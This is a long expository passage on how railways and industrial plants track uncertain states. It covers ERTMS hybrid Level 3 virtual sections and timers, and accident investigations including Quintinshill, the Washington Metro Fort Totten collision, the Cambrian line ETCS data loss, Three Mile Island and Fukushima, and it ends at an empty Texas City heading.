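When giving a train permission to move, the system only has to distinguish "free" from the other three states. Those three differ in how a section becomes free again. An occupied section becomes free when the train leaves, while an ambiguous one becomes unknown. An unknown section usually stays that way until the detector shows that the whole physical section is empty, or until a complete train has driven through slowly enough to stop short of any obstacle. Refund software could likewise mark a timed-out refund "unknown" rather than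 "failed".

The design relies on the physical detectors showing "free" only when no train is there. The EEIG ERTMS Users Group assumes that they do, and treats a broken detector as showing "occupied". When a detector shows that a physical section is free, all the virtual sections within it are marked free. A detector that wrongly showed "free" could therefore clear several virtual sections at once while a train was in them.

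The control system also has to decide how long to wait for a late message and how soon a silent vehicle could have moved. It uses timers for both. The EEIG ERTMS Users Group suggests values for these timers, but the railway chooses which values to use.

| Timer | What it measures | Suggested value | Effect when it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mute | Time since the train's last message | At least 22 seconds | The train's sections become unknown |
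| Disconnect propagation | Time since contact was lost | 5–15 minutes | "Unknown" spreads to neighbouring sections |
| Wait integrity | Time since the train last confirmed it was complete | For example, 1 minute | The next report without a confirmation makes the train's sections ambiguous |
| Integrity loss propagation | Time since the system stopped treating the train as complete | 5–15 minutes for a wrong movement after splitting, about 30 for rolling back | "Unknown" spreads to the sections behind |
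| Shadow train | Time since the train last reported its rear in the previous physical section | 5–10 seconds | The system can't rule out a vehicle following the train |
| Ghost train propagation | Time since an unexplained vehicle entered a physical section | Time to cross the section at low speed | "Unknown" spreads beyond that section |

The spread stops at an empty physical section or at a train that is still in contact. Short timers protect against unreported movements but also delay traffic after brief radio faults.

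### A silent train and a divided train

In one of the EEIG ERTMS Users Group's scenarios, a train loses contact. Suppose physical section A contains virtual sections A1 and A2, and physical section B contains B1, B2 and B3. The train is in A2 and has permission to go as far as the end of B2.

| Event | A2 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train is in contact | Occupied | Free | Free | Free |
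| Contact is lost and the mute timer runs out | Unknown | Free | Free | Free |
| Train moves to B1, and the detectors show A free and B occupied | Free | Unknown | Unknown | Free |
| Train moves to B2, and the disconnect timer runs out | Free | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Train reconnects and reports that it is complete | Free | Unknown | Ambiguous | Unknown |
| Train moves slowly to B3 | Free | Unknown | Unknown | Ambiguous |
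| Train leaves B for the next physical section | Free | Free | Free | Free |

The train's report does not restore the record at once, because the status of B1, just behind the train, is still unknown and B1 might contain another vehicle. In a second scenario, a train reconnects while its permission is still valid and before the "unknown" status has spread to neighbouring sections. The record then immediately shows the section it has left as free.

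A divided train is more dangerous because the front part can correctly report that it is complete. Suppose a coupling breaks while a train is in A2. The front part reports the loss, A2 becomes ambiguous, and both parts brake. The rear part stops in A2 and the front part stops in B1. A2 is now unknown, and when the timer runs out, A1 also becomes unknown in case the wagons roll back. The front part then reports its shorter length, confirms that it is complete, and continues. Each section of B that it leaves becomes unknown because the lost wagons might be following it.

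When the front part leaves B, the system checks whether wagons are following it. The train's report that it has left and the detector's change to "free" must both come within the time the shadow train timer allows. If wagons were following, the detector would normally show "occupied" for longer. In the scenario, B becomes free in time, and the system treats the train as complete again. The wagons keep A occupied, so its sections stay unknown. Because the check depends on timing, it could miss a short vehicle that follows closely enough to clear B within a few seconds.

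The specification also allows the driver to confirm that the train is complete. The EEIG ERTMS Users Group considers this not safe enough for most lines.

"Free" can also be wrong for short periods. When a train stops near the limit of its permission, its front may already be in the next section while the record still shows that section as free. The EEIG ERTMS Users Group suggests reducing this risk by, for example, not allowing trains to approach the same limit from opposite directions. A section can also appear free for a moment if one detector clears before the next one registers the train. A broken rail can make a track circuit show "occupied", but if a complete train then passes through slowly, the virtual sections all become free although the rail is still broken, so the railway has to guard against this separately.

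The gain in capacity depends on whether trains have ETCS equipment and can confirm they are complete. According to *ERTMS L3 Hybrid*, a train with the equipment that can't confirm it is complete also takes up the track behind it, to the end of the physical section. A train without the equipment takes up the whole physical section. Europe's Rail's *D37.3 Requirements specification to FA1 WP8 9* (2025) finds that significant gaps remain, particularly in how well the design works on real lines and under varied conditions. It describes planned case studies on fifteen lines and networks in Spain, France, Sweden and the Netherlands.

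### Formal models of the design

The rules involve so many states and timers that it is hard to foresee every combination by reading them. A formal model expresses the rules in mathematical notation so that software can run them or search for contradictions. The organisers of ABZ 2018, a conference on formal methods, set the design as a challenge for researchers. One participating team reported issues in the concept itself and later updated its model to follow a corrected version of the rules.

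The challenge text, *The Hybrid ERTMS/ETCS Level 3 Case Study*, calls a section free when it contains no part of a train. The EEIG ERTMS Users Group now calls it free when the control system is certain that it contains no train. A model that uses one variable for both the actual state (the first definition) and the recorded state (the second) can't represent a train in a section recorded as free.

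*SysML/KAOS Domain Models and B System Specifications* (2018) avoids this confusion by stating that its model's variables represent the controller's view of the track. The model was run step by step in a tool called ProB. Such a model can show whether the rules contradict each other, but not whether the controller's view is correct. Checking the view requires separate variables for the real trains and assumptions about how the radio and the detectors can fail.

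*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) describes a field demonstration with the company Thales in which Hansen, Leuschel and colleagues used a formal model to control real trains. The model responded to each event in 0.03 to 0.14 seconds. This shows that the rules are precise enough for a computer to follow and that a formal model can run fast enough to control trains, but a demonstration is unlikely to include many rare combinations of faults.

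It is hard to tell how much the models improved the design. The EEIG ERTMS Users Group corrected the rules repeatedly between 2017 and 2026. In its change history, the group links one round of corrections, in April 2018, to a test and doesn't mention formal models. Even correct rules need correct track data. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* checks trackside data against rules from the ETCS specification.

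## Accident reports from railways

A hybrid train detection system has to establish that a section of track is empty before it lets a train in. Signallers did this with bells, lamps and a written register long before equipment could detect trains.

### Block working and Quintinshill

Under the British block system, a signaller who wanted to send a train to the next signal box first asked by bell code whether the line was clear. The second signaller agreed only if the previous train had gone past and nothing else stood in the way. When the train went by, the second signaller looked for the red lamp on its last vehicle, because a missing lamp meant that some wagons might still be on the line. If the lamp was there, the whole train had arrived, and the signaller sent another bell code to report the section clear. Both signallers wrote the times in their registers.

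This worked well for trains that kept moving. When a train stopped at the signal box, the signaller had to remember that it was there. The register helped, and so did a metal collar that fitted over a signal lever to stop anyone from pulling it.

On 22 May 1915, George Meakin, the night signaller at Quintinshill in southern Scotland, moved a northbound local train onto the southbound line to let a late express from London overtake it. James Tinsley, who was taking over from him, had arrived on that train. Soon afterwards, he cleared the signals for a southbound troop train. It ran into the local train, the express ran into the wreckage, and a fire broke out. More than 200 people died. The exact number remains in dispute because the fire destroyed the regiment's roll, according to The National Archives' *The Centenary of the Quintinshill Rail Disaster*.

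A week later, The Spectator (1915) reported that the signalman had admitted to the official inquiry that he forgot the local train. Colonel E. Druitt, who wrote the inquiry's report for the Board of Trade, also criticised the way the two men changed shifts. According to the summary of his findings in *The Quintinshill Rail Disaster*, Tinsley sometimes came to work on the local train, which made him 15 to 30 minutes late. To hide this, Meakin noted train movements after 6 a.m. on a piece of paper, and Tinsley later copied them into the register.

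The register was therefore out of date when Tinsley took over, and he had to update it while running the signal box. Writing each entry at the time also makes a signaller think about where each train is, but copying entries later from a piece of paper may not.

Two other safeguards failed. According to the magazine RAIL, Meakin had not put a collar on the lever of the signal that let the troop train in. If he had, the troop train would at least have slowed down at the edge of the section. Rule 55 required the crew of a stopped train to ask the signaller why they were waiting. The local train's fireman went to the signal box but left without making sure the signallers had followed the rule.

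All these safeguards depended on someone remembering to use them. Tinsley forgot a train that he had just travelled on and that was standing within sight of his signal box.

### Track circuits

A track circuit can show that a train is present even if everyone has forgotten it. British railways were installing them by 1915. In the simplest kind, insulated joints separate one stretch of rail from the next. A battery at one end sends a small current along one rail, through the coil of a relay at the far end, and back along the other rail. The current turns the coil into a magnet, which holds up a metal arm, and the raised arm completes a second circuit that indicates "clear".

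When a train arrives, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, so most of the current flows through the axles instead of the relay. The coil loses its magnetism, the arm drops, and the indication changes to "occupied".

| Condition | Does enough current reach the relay? | Indication |
|---|---|---|
| No train, equipment working | Yes | Clear |
| Train present, equipment working | No | Occupied |
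| Dead battery, loose wire or broken rail | Usually not | Occupied, even with no train |
| Rust or dirt between wheels and rails | Sometimes | May show clear with a train present |
| Current from another source | Yes | Clear, even with a train present |

The most common faults cut off the current, so they stop trains unnecessarily but don't put them in danger. The last two rows show *wrong-side failures*, the railway term for faults that leave the system less safe. These are possible because a track circuit detects trains only indirectly. Its relay responds to current, and "clear" means only that enough current is reaching the relay.

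### Fort Totten

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of another near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train. The official investigation, the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), traced the accident to a track circuit that had stopped detecting trains after a repair five days earlier. (The NTSB is the US National Transportation Safety Board.)

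The Metro's track circuits used a coded audio-frequency signal instead of a steady current. A transmitter in an equipment room sent the signal to the rails through a device called an impedance bond. A second bond at the other end of the circuit picked up the signal and returned it to a receiver in the same room. The receiver raised the relay's arm only if the signal was strong enough and had the right code. This check protected the circuit against most stray currents.

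The same circuits controlled the trains' speed. When a circuit detected a train, the system sent that train a speed command through the rails. A train that received no command treated its speed limit as 0 mph.

Early on 17 June, a crew replaced the transmitter's bond on circuit B2-304, which was 738 feet long. The new bond came from a different manufacturer than the transmitter and receiver, and the crew had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% before the relay would indicate a vacant track. At this setting, the transmitter's amplifier produced strong bursts of unwanted signal, called parasitic oscillation, which reached the receiver through the metal equipment rack instead of the rails. The circuit's code could exclude most foreign signals, but these bursts were synchronized with the transmitter's own coded signal, so the receiver accepted them as genuine.

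The fault depended on the exact power setting. In later tests, it disappeared when investigators raised the power to 60% or lowered it to 30%.

### Five days of missed trains

Technicians test a track circuit with a *shunt*, a device that connects the rails electrically as a train's axle would. The crew leader told investigators that she had placed a shunt at three points along B2-304 and that the circuit had detected it each time. After the accident, the circuit detected a shunt reliably at the transmitter end, intermittently at the receiver end, and not at all in the middle.

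The stored data could not show whether she had made all three tests, because the circuit kept switching to "occupied" by itself during the repair. This may also explain how the circuit could have passed the tests. If the relay happened to drop just as she put the shunt down, the test would have looked successful.

Her supervisor told the crew to watch two trains go through before leaving. They noticed no problem, but the recorded data show that the circuit did not detect the first train. Later that day, maintenance technicians tested the circuit with a single shunt, placed ten feet inside the transmitter end, as they believed their instructions required. The circuit passed because it still worked at that location, though nowhere else.

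The control centre had opened a work order for the erratic circuit, but these technicians did not know about it, and nobody acted on it before the accident. Technicians completed 48 other work orders in that period. Work that affected train movements took priority, and a circuit that wrongly showed "vacant" did not hold up any trains for long.

Over the next five days, the circuit failed to detect almost every train. As each train entered, it lost its speed command and began to slow down. It then coasted onto the next circuit, which detected it and restored the command. Investigators found no report of this from any driver.

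A collision was likely only if a train stopped entirely within the faulty circuit. Each car was about 75 feet long, so a six-car train took up about 450 of the circuit's 738 feet and had less than 300 feet to stop undetected. Most trains were going fast enough to coast past this stretch. On 22 June, the driver of train 214 was controlling his speed manually in heavy traffic and entered at about 25 mph, although the limit was 45 mph. When his limit dropped to 0, he stopped inside the circuit and assumed that he was too close to the train ahead.

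Behind train 214, train 112 was running automatically and had also received a 0 mph command. After 39 seconds, the system was no longer detecting train 214 and sent train 112 a 55 mph command. A curve and a fence hid the stopped train. Train 112's driver could have seen part of it from about 1,180 feet away, but all of it only from 470 feet, which takes about six seconds to cover at 55 mph. She applied the emergency brake too late. When investigators examined the relay, it still indicated that the track was vacant, although both trains were standing on it.

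The control centre's software would have raised an alarm each time the circuit gave a false reading. It raised about 8,000 such alarms a week across the network, roughly 5,000 for tracks wrongly shown as "occupied" and 3,000 for those wrongly shown as "vacant". About 100 of the network's 3,000 track circuits caused most of the alarms. The transit authority had classed these alarms as minor, so the software deleted any that a controller had not acknowledged within 60 seconds.

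The software also removed a train from the screen without an alarm if all signs of it disappeared for 30 seconds. Its designers had added this feature because faulty circuits produced more than 1,000 non-existent trains a week. A real train that disappeared looked the same as one of these errors. The system that calculated safe speeds did not use past data, so it could not take into account that a train had entered the circuit and never left.

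### Rosslyn and the missing test procedure

The Metro had come close to the same accident four years earlier. On 7 June 2005, a track circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect a stopped train, and the train behind received a command to keep going. Its driver saw the train ahead and stopped about 50 feet short of it. When his train later moved forward into the same circuit, the circuit failed to detect it too, and the driver of the next train stopped about 20 feet behind it.

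An engineer learned of the emergency braking about an hour and a half later, when he overheard someone mention it. He and his colleagues suspected a short between two cables. They couldn't test this fully, because the circuit began detecting trains again when they cut a tie that held the cables together. They replaced every component without establishing the cause. One engineer kept and examined the old transmitter and receiver modules, but his equipment couldn't measure frequencies high enough to show the oscillation.

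In August 2009, the same modules had parasitic oscillation similar to that at Fort Totten. Stored data showed that the Rosslyn circuit had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least October 1988, when the available records begin.

After the Rosslyn incident, the engineers wrote a program that searched the stored data for trains that disappeared too soon. At 55 mph, a four-car train takes nearly four seconds to cross from one circuit to the next. If a circuit becomes vacant less than three seconds after the next one becomes occupied, it has probably stopped detecting the train while it was still there. The engineers recommended running the program once a month. A superintendent later testified that managers had told him they were running it monthly or even weekly, but he found no records of the runs.

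The transit authority also changed its test. In a June 2005 bulletin, it warned that a circuit could detect trains near its ends but miss them in the middle, and told technicians to place a shunt in the middle too. In an October 2006 bulletin, it required three shunts whenever a crew combined the new bonds with the old modules, the combination later installed by the crew at Fort Totten.

None of the technicians investigators interviewed was familiar with the new procedure, although they had worked for the Metro for an average of 15 years. The superintendent thought the bulletins had been distributed unevenly, but he couldn't check because the authority kept the signature sheets for only two years. The older instruction still called for one shunt, and the form for recording results had boxes for only two positions.

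The NTSB concluded that the three-shunt test would have revealed the fault at Fort Totten. This seems likely, since after the accident the circuit failed to detect a shunt placed in the middle. But if the crew leader's account is right, she performed that test and the circuit passed.

The history of another nearby circuit, B1-245, also suggests that a passed test was weak evidence that a circuit worked. From December 2007, technicians repeatedly adjusted B1-245, replaced its bonds and recorded that it had passed its checks, yet it kept failing to detect trains. The failures stopped only in August 2009, when they replaced the transmitter and receiver modules.

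The manufacturer's maintenance schedule would not have helped either, because the signal strength and frequency measurements it called for did not reveal the bursts. The NTSB recommended removing all modules of this generation from service and checking the occupancy data in real time, so that the system could raise an alert when a train disappeared from it. By the time the NTSB issued its report, the transit authority was running an improved version of the search program twice a day.

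### Graniteville

Some American lines have no signals. Trains run with a dispatcher's permission, and crews set many of the switches by hand. If a crew leaves a switch in the wrong position, there may be nothing to warn the next train in time.

On 5 January 2005, a Norfolk Southern crew parked a train on an industrial track at Graniteville, South Carolina, and left at about 7 p.m. without returning the main-line switch to its normal position. At about 2:39 the next morning, a freight train reached the switch at 47 mph, according to the NTSB's *Collision of Norfolk Southern Freight Train 192* (2005). The switch diverted it onto the industrial track, where it hit the parked train. The collision punctured a tank car and released chlorine gas, and nine people died.

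When the crew began work at the site, they had only 50 minutes left before the legal limit of 12 hours on duty. The brakeman later told the NTSB that he was sure "in his mind" that everything was in the right position when he left, but he was not "100 percent" sure that he had reset the main-line switch.

The Federal Railroad Administration's first response, five days after the accident, was to announce a safety advisory on switching procedures (FRA, 2005). Under the advisory, railroads should document each change of a hand-operated switch on unsignalled track and report it to the crew and the dispatcher, according to Progressive Railroading's *FRA to issue safety advisory on switching procedures* (2005). Filling in a form might have reminded the brakeman to check the switch, but a person who wrongly believes that he has reset a switch may also write down that he has.

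The NTSB found that the lack of any device to remind the crew of the switch's position had contributed to the accident. Progressive Railroading's *NTSB issues recommendations on preventing train accidents, haz-mat mishaps* (2005) reported that the NTSB proposed an automatic device that would show workers the switch's position by a visual or electronic signal. Workers would then not have to rely on anyone's memory. The NTSB also proposed that trains on unsignalled lines go slowly enough to stop before a misaligned switch. This would make journeys longer, but it would protect trains even when everyone was wrong about the switch's position.

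A railway with signals can face the same problem when it turns them off. In April 2024, CSX suspended the signals on part of a line in Georgia for maintenance. The NTSB's *CSX Transportation Head-on Train Collision* (2025) reports that a conductor had to return four switches to their normal positions by hand. He later told investigators that they had been difficult to move, according to Trains' *Improperly lined switch, railroad procedures cited in 2024 CSX head-on collision*. A train approaching at 39 mph came upon a misaligned switch. It braked but hit a parked train, injuring three crew members. Suspending the signals made the railway depend on the conductor's work and made a mistake harder for an approaching crew to detect.

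### The Cambrian line

The failure on the Cambrian line in Wales involved speed limits rather than the position of a train. The line has used ETCS since 2011. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train its permission to move and its speed limits. These appear on a screen in the driver's cab, and equipment on the train enforces them. In October 2017, the line had seven temporary speed restrictions, all near level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming.

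Shortly after 11 p.m. on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted automatically. It did this 10 to 12 times a year, as a safe response to situations that its programmers had not foreseen. The restart erased the temporary restrictions, which the computer stored in memory that does not survive a restart. A separate server should then have sent them again. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), explains why it did not.

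| Where the restrictions should appear | Before the restart | After the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Radio block centre | All seven | None |
| Signallers' screen | All seven, marked as active | All seven, marked as active |
| Drivers' screens | Reduced speed limits | Normal speed limits |
| Signallers' printed list | All seven | All seven |

The server's program had several parts, called *threads*, that ran at the same time. One communicated with the signallers' screen and another with the radio block centre. An "Operation thread" passed data between these two and checked that the restrictions in the radio block centre matched those the signallers had entered.

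The manufacturer, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi STS), built a replica of the system and stopped the Operation thread. No alarm went off, because the other two threads kept confirming every half-second that their connections were working, and no alarm covered the Operation thread itself. That thread normally sent the screen new data only when something had changed, so once it stopped, the screen kept showing the old restrictions.

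The thread probably stopped because of a corrupted database. The server stored each restriction in two forms with the same identifier, one giving its position in kilometres and the other its distance from a balise. In the laboratory, the thread stopped when it tried to load restrictions whose identifiers no longer matched. It loaded the restrictions when a server restarted or the standby server took over.

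This explanation requires the database to become corrupted, a server to load the bad data, and the radio block centre to restart, in that order. Until the restart, trains would still receive the correct limits, because the radio block centre still held them. The fault could stay hidden for any length of time, unless someone tried to change a restriction and got an error message.

RAIB found strong evidence for this explanation but couldn't confirm it because staff had deleted the database and overwritten the event logs while restoring the service.

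### Why the signallers' check failed

ETCS equipment was required to have no more than about one dangerous failure in a billion hours. The server's design met only a lower standard, so Ansaldo STS added a human check. After every restart, the signallers had to compare the restrictions on the screen with a printed list before they could click a button to resume service.

This check compared the screen with the printed list, so it could not reveal a difference between the screen and the radio block centre. The screen still showed the restrictions from before the restart, so it matched the printed list. The server's software should have kept the button disabled if the data was inconsistent, but this safeguard failed too.

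For the check to work, the data on the screen had to reach it by a different path from the one the server used to send restrictions to the radio block centre, but both paths went through the Operation thread. Ansaldo STS's engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and its team in Spain wrote the program. The requirements did not include separate paths, and RAIB thought the team in Spain probably did not know they were necessary. The reviewers at Network Rail, which owns the line, and at Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent assessor, did not notice the omission.

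On a French high-speed line that was getting a related version of the system, Ansaldo STS changed the radio block centre to keep temporary restrictions through a restart. It did not make the same change on the Cambrian line, because it considered the signallers' check sufficient.

The failure produced two small signs. During a normal restart, the flags that mark restrictions on the signallers' screen turn red, disappear, and come back one at a time in green. When the Operation thread has stopped, the green flags all come back at once. An error message also appears briefly on a terminal in the equipment room. But no procedure required the signallers to watch the flags, nobody normally worked in the equipment room, and neither the training nor the manual explained the message.

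### Discovery and repair

The next morning, the first three trains ran over the affected line without the restrictions, and none of their drivers reported a problem. At about 10:02, a fourth train went through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth at about 80 km/h. Its driver then reported that the information on his screen was wrong.

The driver had a source of information that did not depend on the server, a weekly notice of temporary restrictions that railway rules require drivers to read. This restriction had been in place since 2014. But three other drivers had the same notice, so it was not a reliable safeguard. ETCS is meant to make it unnecessary for drivers to remember restrictions, and they may trust the screen more than their memory.

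Technicians restarted the computers several times without success. In one end-state check, a test train received none of the restrictions. The signallers could not see this because their screen showed all the restrictions as active. Staff eventually deleted the server's database and entered the restrictions again by hand. A second test run confirmed that the train was receiving them, and normal service resumed at 15:50.

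At first, Network Rail required staff to repeat this procedure, including the test train, after every restart. It later replaced the procedure with a second restart and a check of the restrictions against a separate data logger. Maintenance staff also checked every day that trains were receiving the restrictions.

The permanent fix came into use in May 2022, according to a letter from the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (Stewart, 2024). The radio block centre now stores temporary restrictions in memory that keeps its contents through a restart. Tests showed that the 2017 failure could no longer occur, and the regulator closed the last recommendations in March 2024.

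According to the letter, the main evidence for the new software's safety was compliance with European standards for developing it, rather than these tests, because no amount of ordinary testing can guarantee how software will behave. Earlier editions of those standards had also applied to the original system and required its designers to look for single points of failure, but neither the designers nor the reviewers found this one.

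An annex to the letter describes a different design on HS1, the high-speed line from London to the Channel Tunnel. When the control system there restarts, it reads the current restrictions from the signalling equipment that enforces them, so the signallers' screen starts with fresh data instead of an old copy.

### Failures that caused no accident

The Sun Journal, a newspaper, cites Federal Railroad Administration figures of 751 accidents involving misaligned switches between January 2001 and December 2003, or about five a week. These figures do not include switches that crews left in the wrong position but someone corrected before a train arrived, so they cannot show how often a misaligned switch causes an accident.

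The Washington Metro's control centre stored its track data, so the failures that caused no harm are also on record. Investigators could see that the Fort Totten circuit had failed to detect trains for five days before the collision, and that the Rosslyn circuit had done so intermittently for more than 16 years before the two near-collisions. On the Cambrian line, nobody can tell how long the server had been faulty before the restart exposed the fault.

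In late 2009, Metro technicians also tested 1,482 track circuits across the network for parasitic oscillation. They found it in both the transmitter and receiver modules of 82 circuits, and in eight of these it was strong enough to need correction.

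## Accident reports from nuclear plants, refineries and power grids

The control room at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had a lamp for a valve, but the lamp did not respond to the valve's position, whereas the Washington Metro's track circuits were at least designed to detect trains.

### Three Mile Island

The plant's second reactor heated water under such high pressure that it did not normally boil. The water carried the heat to steam generators, where a separate supply of water turned to steam for the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, kept the pressure steady. If the pressure got too high, a relief valve on top of the tank opened and let steam out through a drain pipe. If that valve stuck open, the operators could close a backup valve called the *block valve*.

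Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor system rose, and the relief valve opened as designed. Eight seconds into the accident the reactor shut itself down, but radioactive decay kept heating the fuel. The relief valve should have closed at 13 seconds, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes the reactor system lost about 32,000 gallons of water, more than a third of its capacity.

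The lamp showed only that the electric power used to open the relief valve was off, but the operators assumed that the valve had shut. The plant had added the lamp after the valve stuck open a year earlier. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants built by the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, which had not told its customers.

The operators also had several indirect signs of the leak.

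| Sign | Cause | The crew's response |
|---|---|---|
| Drain pipe at up to 285°F (141°C) | Steam escaping through the relief valve | Put it down to an old leak and leftover heat |
| Pressuriser level rising while pressure fell | Steam forming in the reactor and pushing water into the pressuriser | Concluded that the system had too much water |
| Water in the containment building's sump, with an alarm at 4:11 | Overflow from the tank that collected the escaping steam | Stopped the sump pumps, because the water might be radioactive |
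| High neutron count at 4:20 | Steam bubbles in the core | Did not recognise what it meant |
| Rising temperature and pressure in the containment building | Escaping steam | Turned on coolers and fans |
| Coolant pumps shaking after 5:00 | Steam mixed with the water in the pumps | Switched the pumps off to protect them |

The drain pipe's temperature was the most specific of these signs. One emergency procedure listed 200°F as an indication of an open relief valve, and under another, operators were to close the block valve at 130°F. But the relief valve or one near it had been leaking slightly, and the pipe had been well above 130°F for weeks. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, later testified that he had seen about 198°F in the logs and remembered readings just over 200°F. He recalled a reading of about 230°F on the morning of the accident. He knew that the valve had opened briefly, so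 he expected the pipe to be hot for a while.

A hot pipe was weak evidence of an open valve at a plant where the pipe was always hot. At 4:05, leftover heat was a reasonable explanation for the reading. But leftover heat fades, so a pipe that was still very hot an hour later was much stronger evidence that the valve was open.

The pressuriser level reading did more harm because the operators acted on it. The reactor had no gauge for the water above the core, so they used the level in this one tank to judge how much water was in the whole system. This worked as long as the rest of the system was full. Once water began to boil in the reactor, the steam forced water into the pressuriser. The gauge then correctly showed the tank's level rising while the system was losing water, and the operators misjudged how much was left in the reactor.

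The operators had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because that would make the pressure hard to control. Two emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. Less than five minutes into the accident, Edward Frederick, one of the operators, shut down one pump and reduced the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The crew then began draining water from the system.

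The operators also had to deal with about 100 alarms that went off within minutes. Two valves that should have let emergency water into the steam generators were closed, and this time the lamps on the panel were correct. A maintenance tag covered one lamp, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. Nobody noticed the closed valves for eight minutes. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, but it added to the confusion.

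At about 6 a.m., Leland Rogers, the manufacturer's representative at the plant, asked on a conference call whether the block valve was shut. Someone went to find out, and Rogers heard back that it was. The operators closed it at 6:22. It is unclear who suggested this. Frederick testified that a supervisor from the next shift did, but also that the crew could think of nothing else to do.

The pressure then began to rise. Closing the block valve would have been a useful test at any time that morning, because a change in pressure would have revealed the leak. By 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the core may have been above the water. The operators did not turn the emergency pumps fully on again until nearly an hour after the leak stopped.

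### Davis-Besse and Beznau

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. According to the introduction to *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (Derivan, 2014), the first 20 minutes were virtually identical to those at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse crew also turned off the emergency pumps when the pressuriser level rose. Then Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor, realised what was happening, and the crew stopped the leak before it damaged the core.

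The Beznau plant in Switzerland had a similar fault in 1974. According to a reader's comment on the blog of Devanney, a writer on nuclear power, the operators diagnosed it in only about three minutes because the control room had a mechanical indicator of the valve's position. The commenter cites the Rogovin report, the inquiry into Three Mile Island that the NRC commissioned. But that report's passages on indicators concern plants built by Westinghouse, Beznau's manufacturer, in general, so they make the claim about Beznau plausible but don't confirm it.

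The crew with the best indicator found the fault fastest, but the indicator may not be the reason. Beznau had a different manufacturer, and its crew had different training. Davis-Besse was running at only 9% power and Three Mile Island at 97%, so the Davis-Besse crew had much less heat to remove and more time. Three crews are also too few to separate the effect of an indicator from the luck of having someone present who thinks of the right explanation. A fairer comparison would include the other occasions when relief valves stuck open, with the indicator each control room had and the time each crew took to find the fault.

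### The rule on valve indicators

After the accident, the NRC required better valve indicators at American plants. The NRC's *Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves* describes item II.D.3 of the agency's action plan, which required every holder of an operating licence and every applicant to show the position of relief and safety valves in the control room. The federal regulation for new plants requires "direct indication" of whether the valves are open or closed.

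The NRC accepted either a device that detects the valve's position or a reliable sign of flow in the discharge pipe. EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, evaluated a way to detect flow using microphone-like sensors that technicians attach to the outside of the valve or a nearby pipe. Steam rushing through an open valve is much louder than the background noise when the valve is tightly shut.

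An acoustic sensor detects flow directly but indicates the valve's position only indirectly. Flow is arguably more important to the operators, because it is what empties the reactor. A position switch could show "closed" on a valve that still leaks through a damaged seat. An acoustic sensor would be more likely to detect the leak, although noise from a neighbouring valve might also affect its reading.

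The BWR Owners' Group's *Regulatory Relaxation for the Post Accident SRV Position Indication System* (2004) reviewed the benefits of a separate indicator for use after accidents in boiling-water reactors, as part of a case for relaxing the requirement.

The NRC also required instruments that would show unambiguously when the core was not getting enough cooling. These addressed the operators' other false belief at Three Mile Island, their misreading of the pressuriser level, which a valve indicator alone would not have corrected.

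### Fukushima Daiichi unit 1

All these indicators need electricity. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake off the coast of Japan disconnected the Fukushima Daiichi plant from the grid, and about 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded its backup generators and batteries. Almost all the lamps and gauges in the control room for unit 1 stopped working.

Unit 1 had a cooling system called an *isolation condenser*. Steam from the reactor rises through pipes into a tank of cool water, condenses, and flows back down by gravity. The system needs no pump, so it should keep working without power as long as its valves are open. It started automatically after the earthquake but cooled the reactor faster than the procedures allowed, so the operators stopped and started it by closing and opening a valve. They last closed the valve shortly before the tsunami arrived.

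The condenser's other valves had a safety circuit that closed them if a pipe broke, to prevent radioactive steam from escaping. The circuit was designed to fail safe, so it would also close them if it lost control power. As the batteries failed, it sent the order to close. The valves inside the containment building ran on a different supply, so how far they moved depended on when that supply failed too.

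This design protected against a broken pipe but was dangerous when the condenser was the only thing cooling the reactor. It also meant that the crew's last command was not a reliable guide to the valves' positions, because the circuit had moved some valves without the crew touching a switch.

At 6:18 p.m., some lamps came back on and showed two of the valves closed. The operators opened them and saw steam above the building, a sign that the condenser was working. The steam soon stopped. Fearing that the tank had run out of water, they closed one valve again at 6:25. According to the Japanese government's investigation committee, the managers in the plant's emergency centre did not learn that the valve had been closed and still believed that the condenser was cooling the reactor. None of the operators on duty had ever had to use the condenser before that day, so they had little experience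 of how much steam to expect.

The water-level gauge supported the managers' belief. At 9:19 p.m., running on temporary power, it showed the water 20 cm above the top of the fuel. TEPCO, the plant's owner, later calculated that the water had fallen below the top of the fuel at about 6 p.m.

The gauge measured the water level in the reactor indirectly, by comparing the pressure of that water with the pressure of a second column of water in a pipe that was supposed to stay full. The pressure difference is proportional to *H* − *h*, where *H* is the height of the full column and *h* is the level in the reactor, and the gauge calculates *h* from it. When the containment building overheated, water boiled out of the second column. If the column loses 2 metres, the pressure difference shrinks just as it would if the reactor had gained 2 metres, so the gauge reads 2 metres too high.

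The managers had two pieces of evidence for their false belief that the condenser was working, and the same accident had made both unreliable in different ways. The power cut closed the condenser's valves, and the loss of cooling helped create the heat that made the water-level gauge inaccurate. Shortly before midnight, a very high pressure reading in the containment vessel convinced the plant's manager that the condenser was not working. When workers recalibrated the gauge two months later, they found the water more than 5 metres below the top of the fuel.

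Japan's safety rules, in force since July 2013, require nuclear plants to have a way of estimating important quantities when the normal instruments can't measure them. In the United States, the NRC ordered plants in 2012 to install reliable level gauges in their spent fuel pools. During the Fukushima accident, officials had not known whether one of the plant's pools still held enough water.

### Texas City

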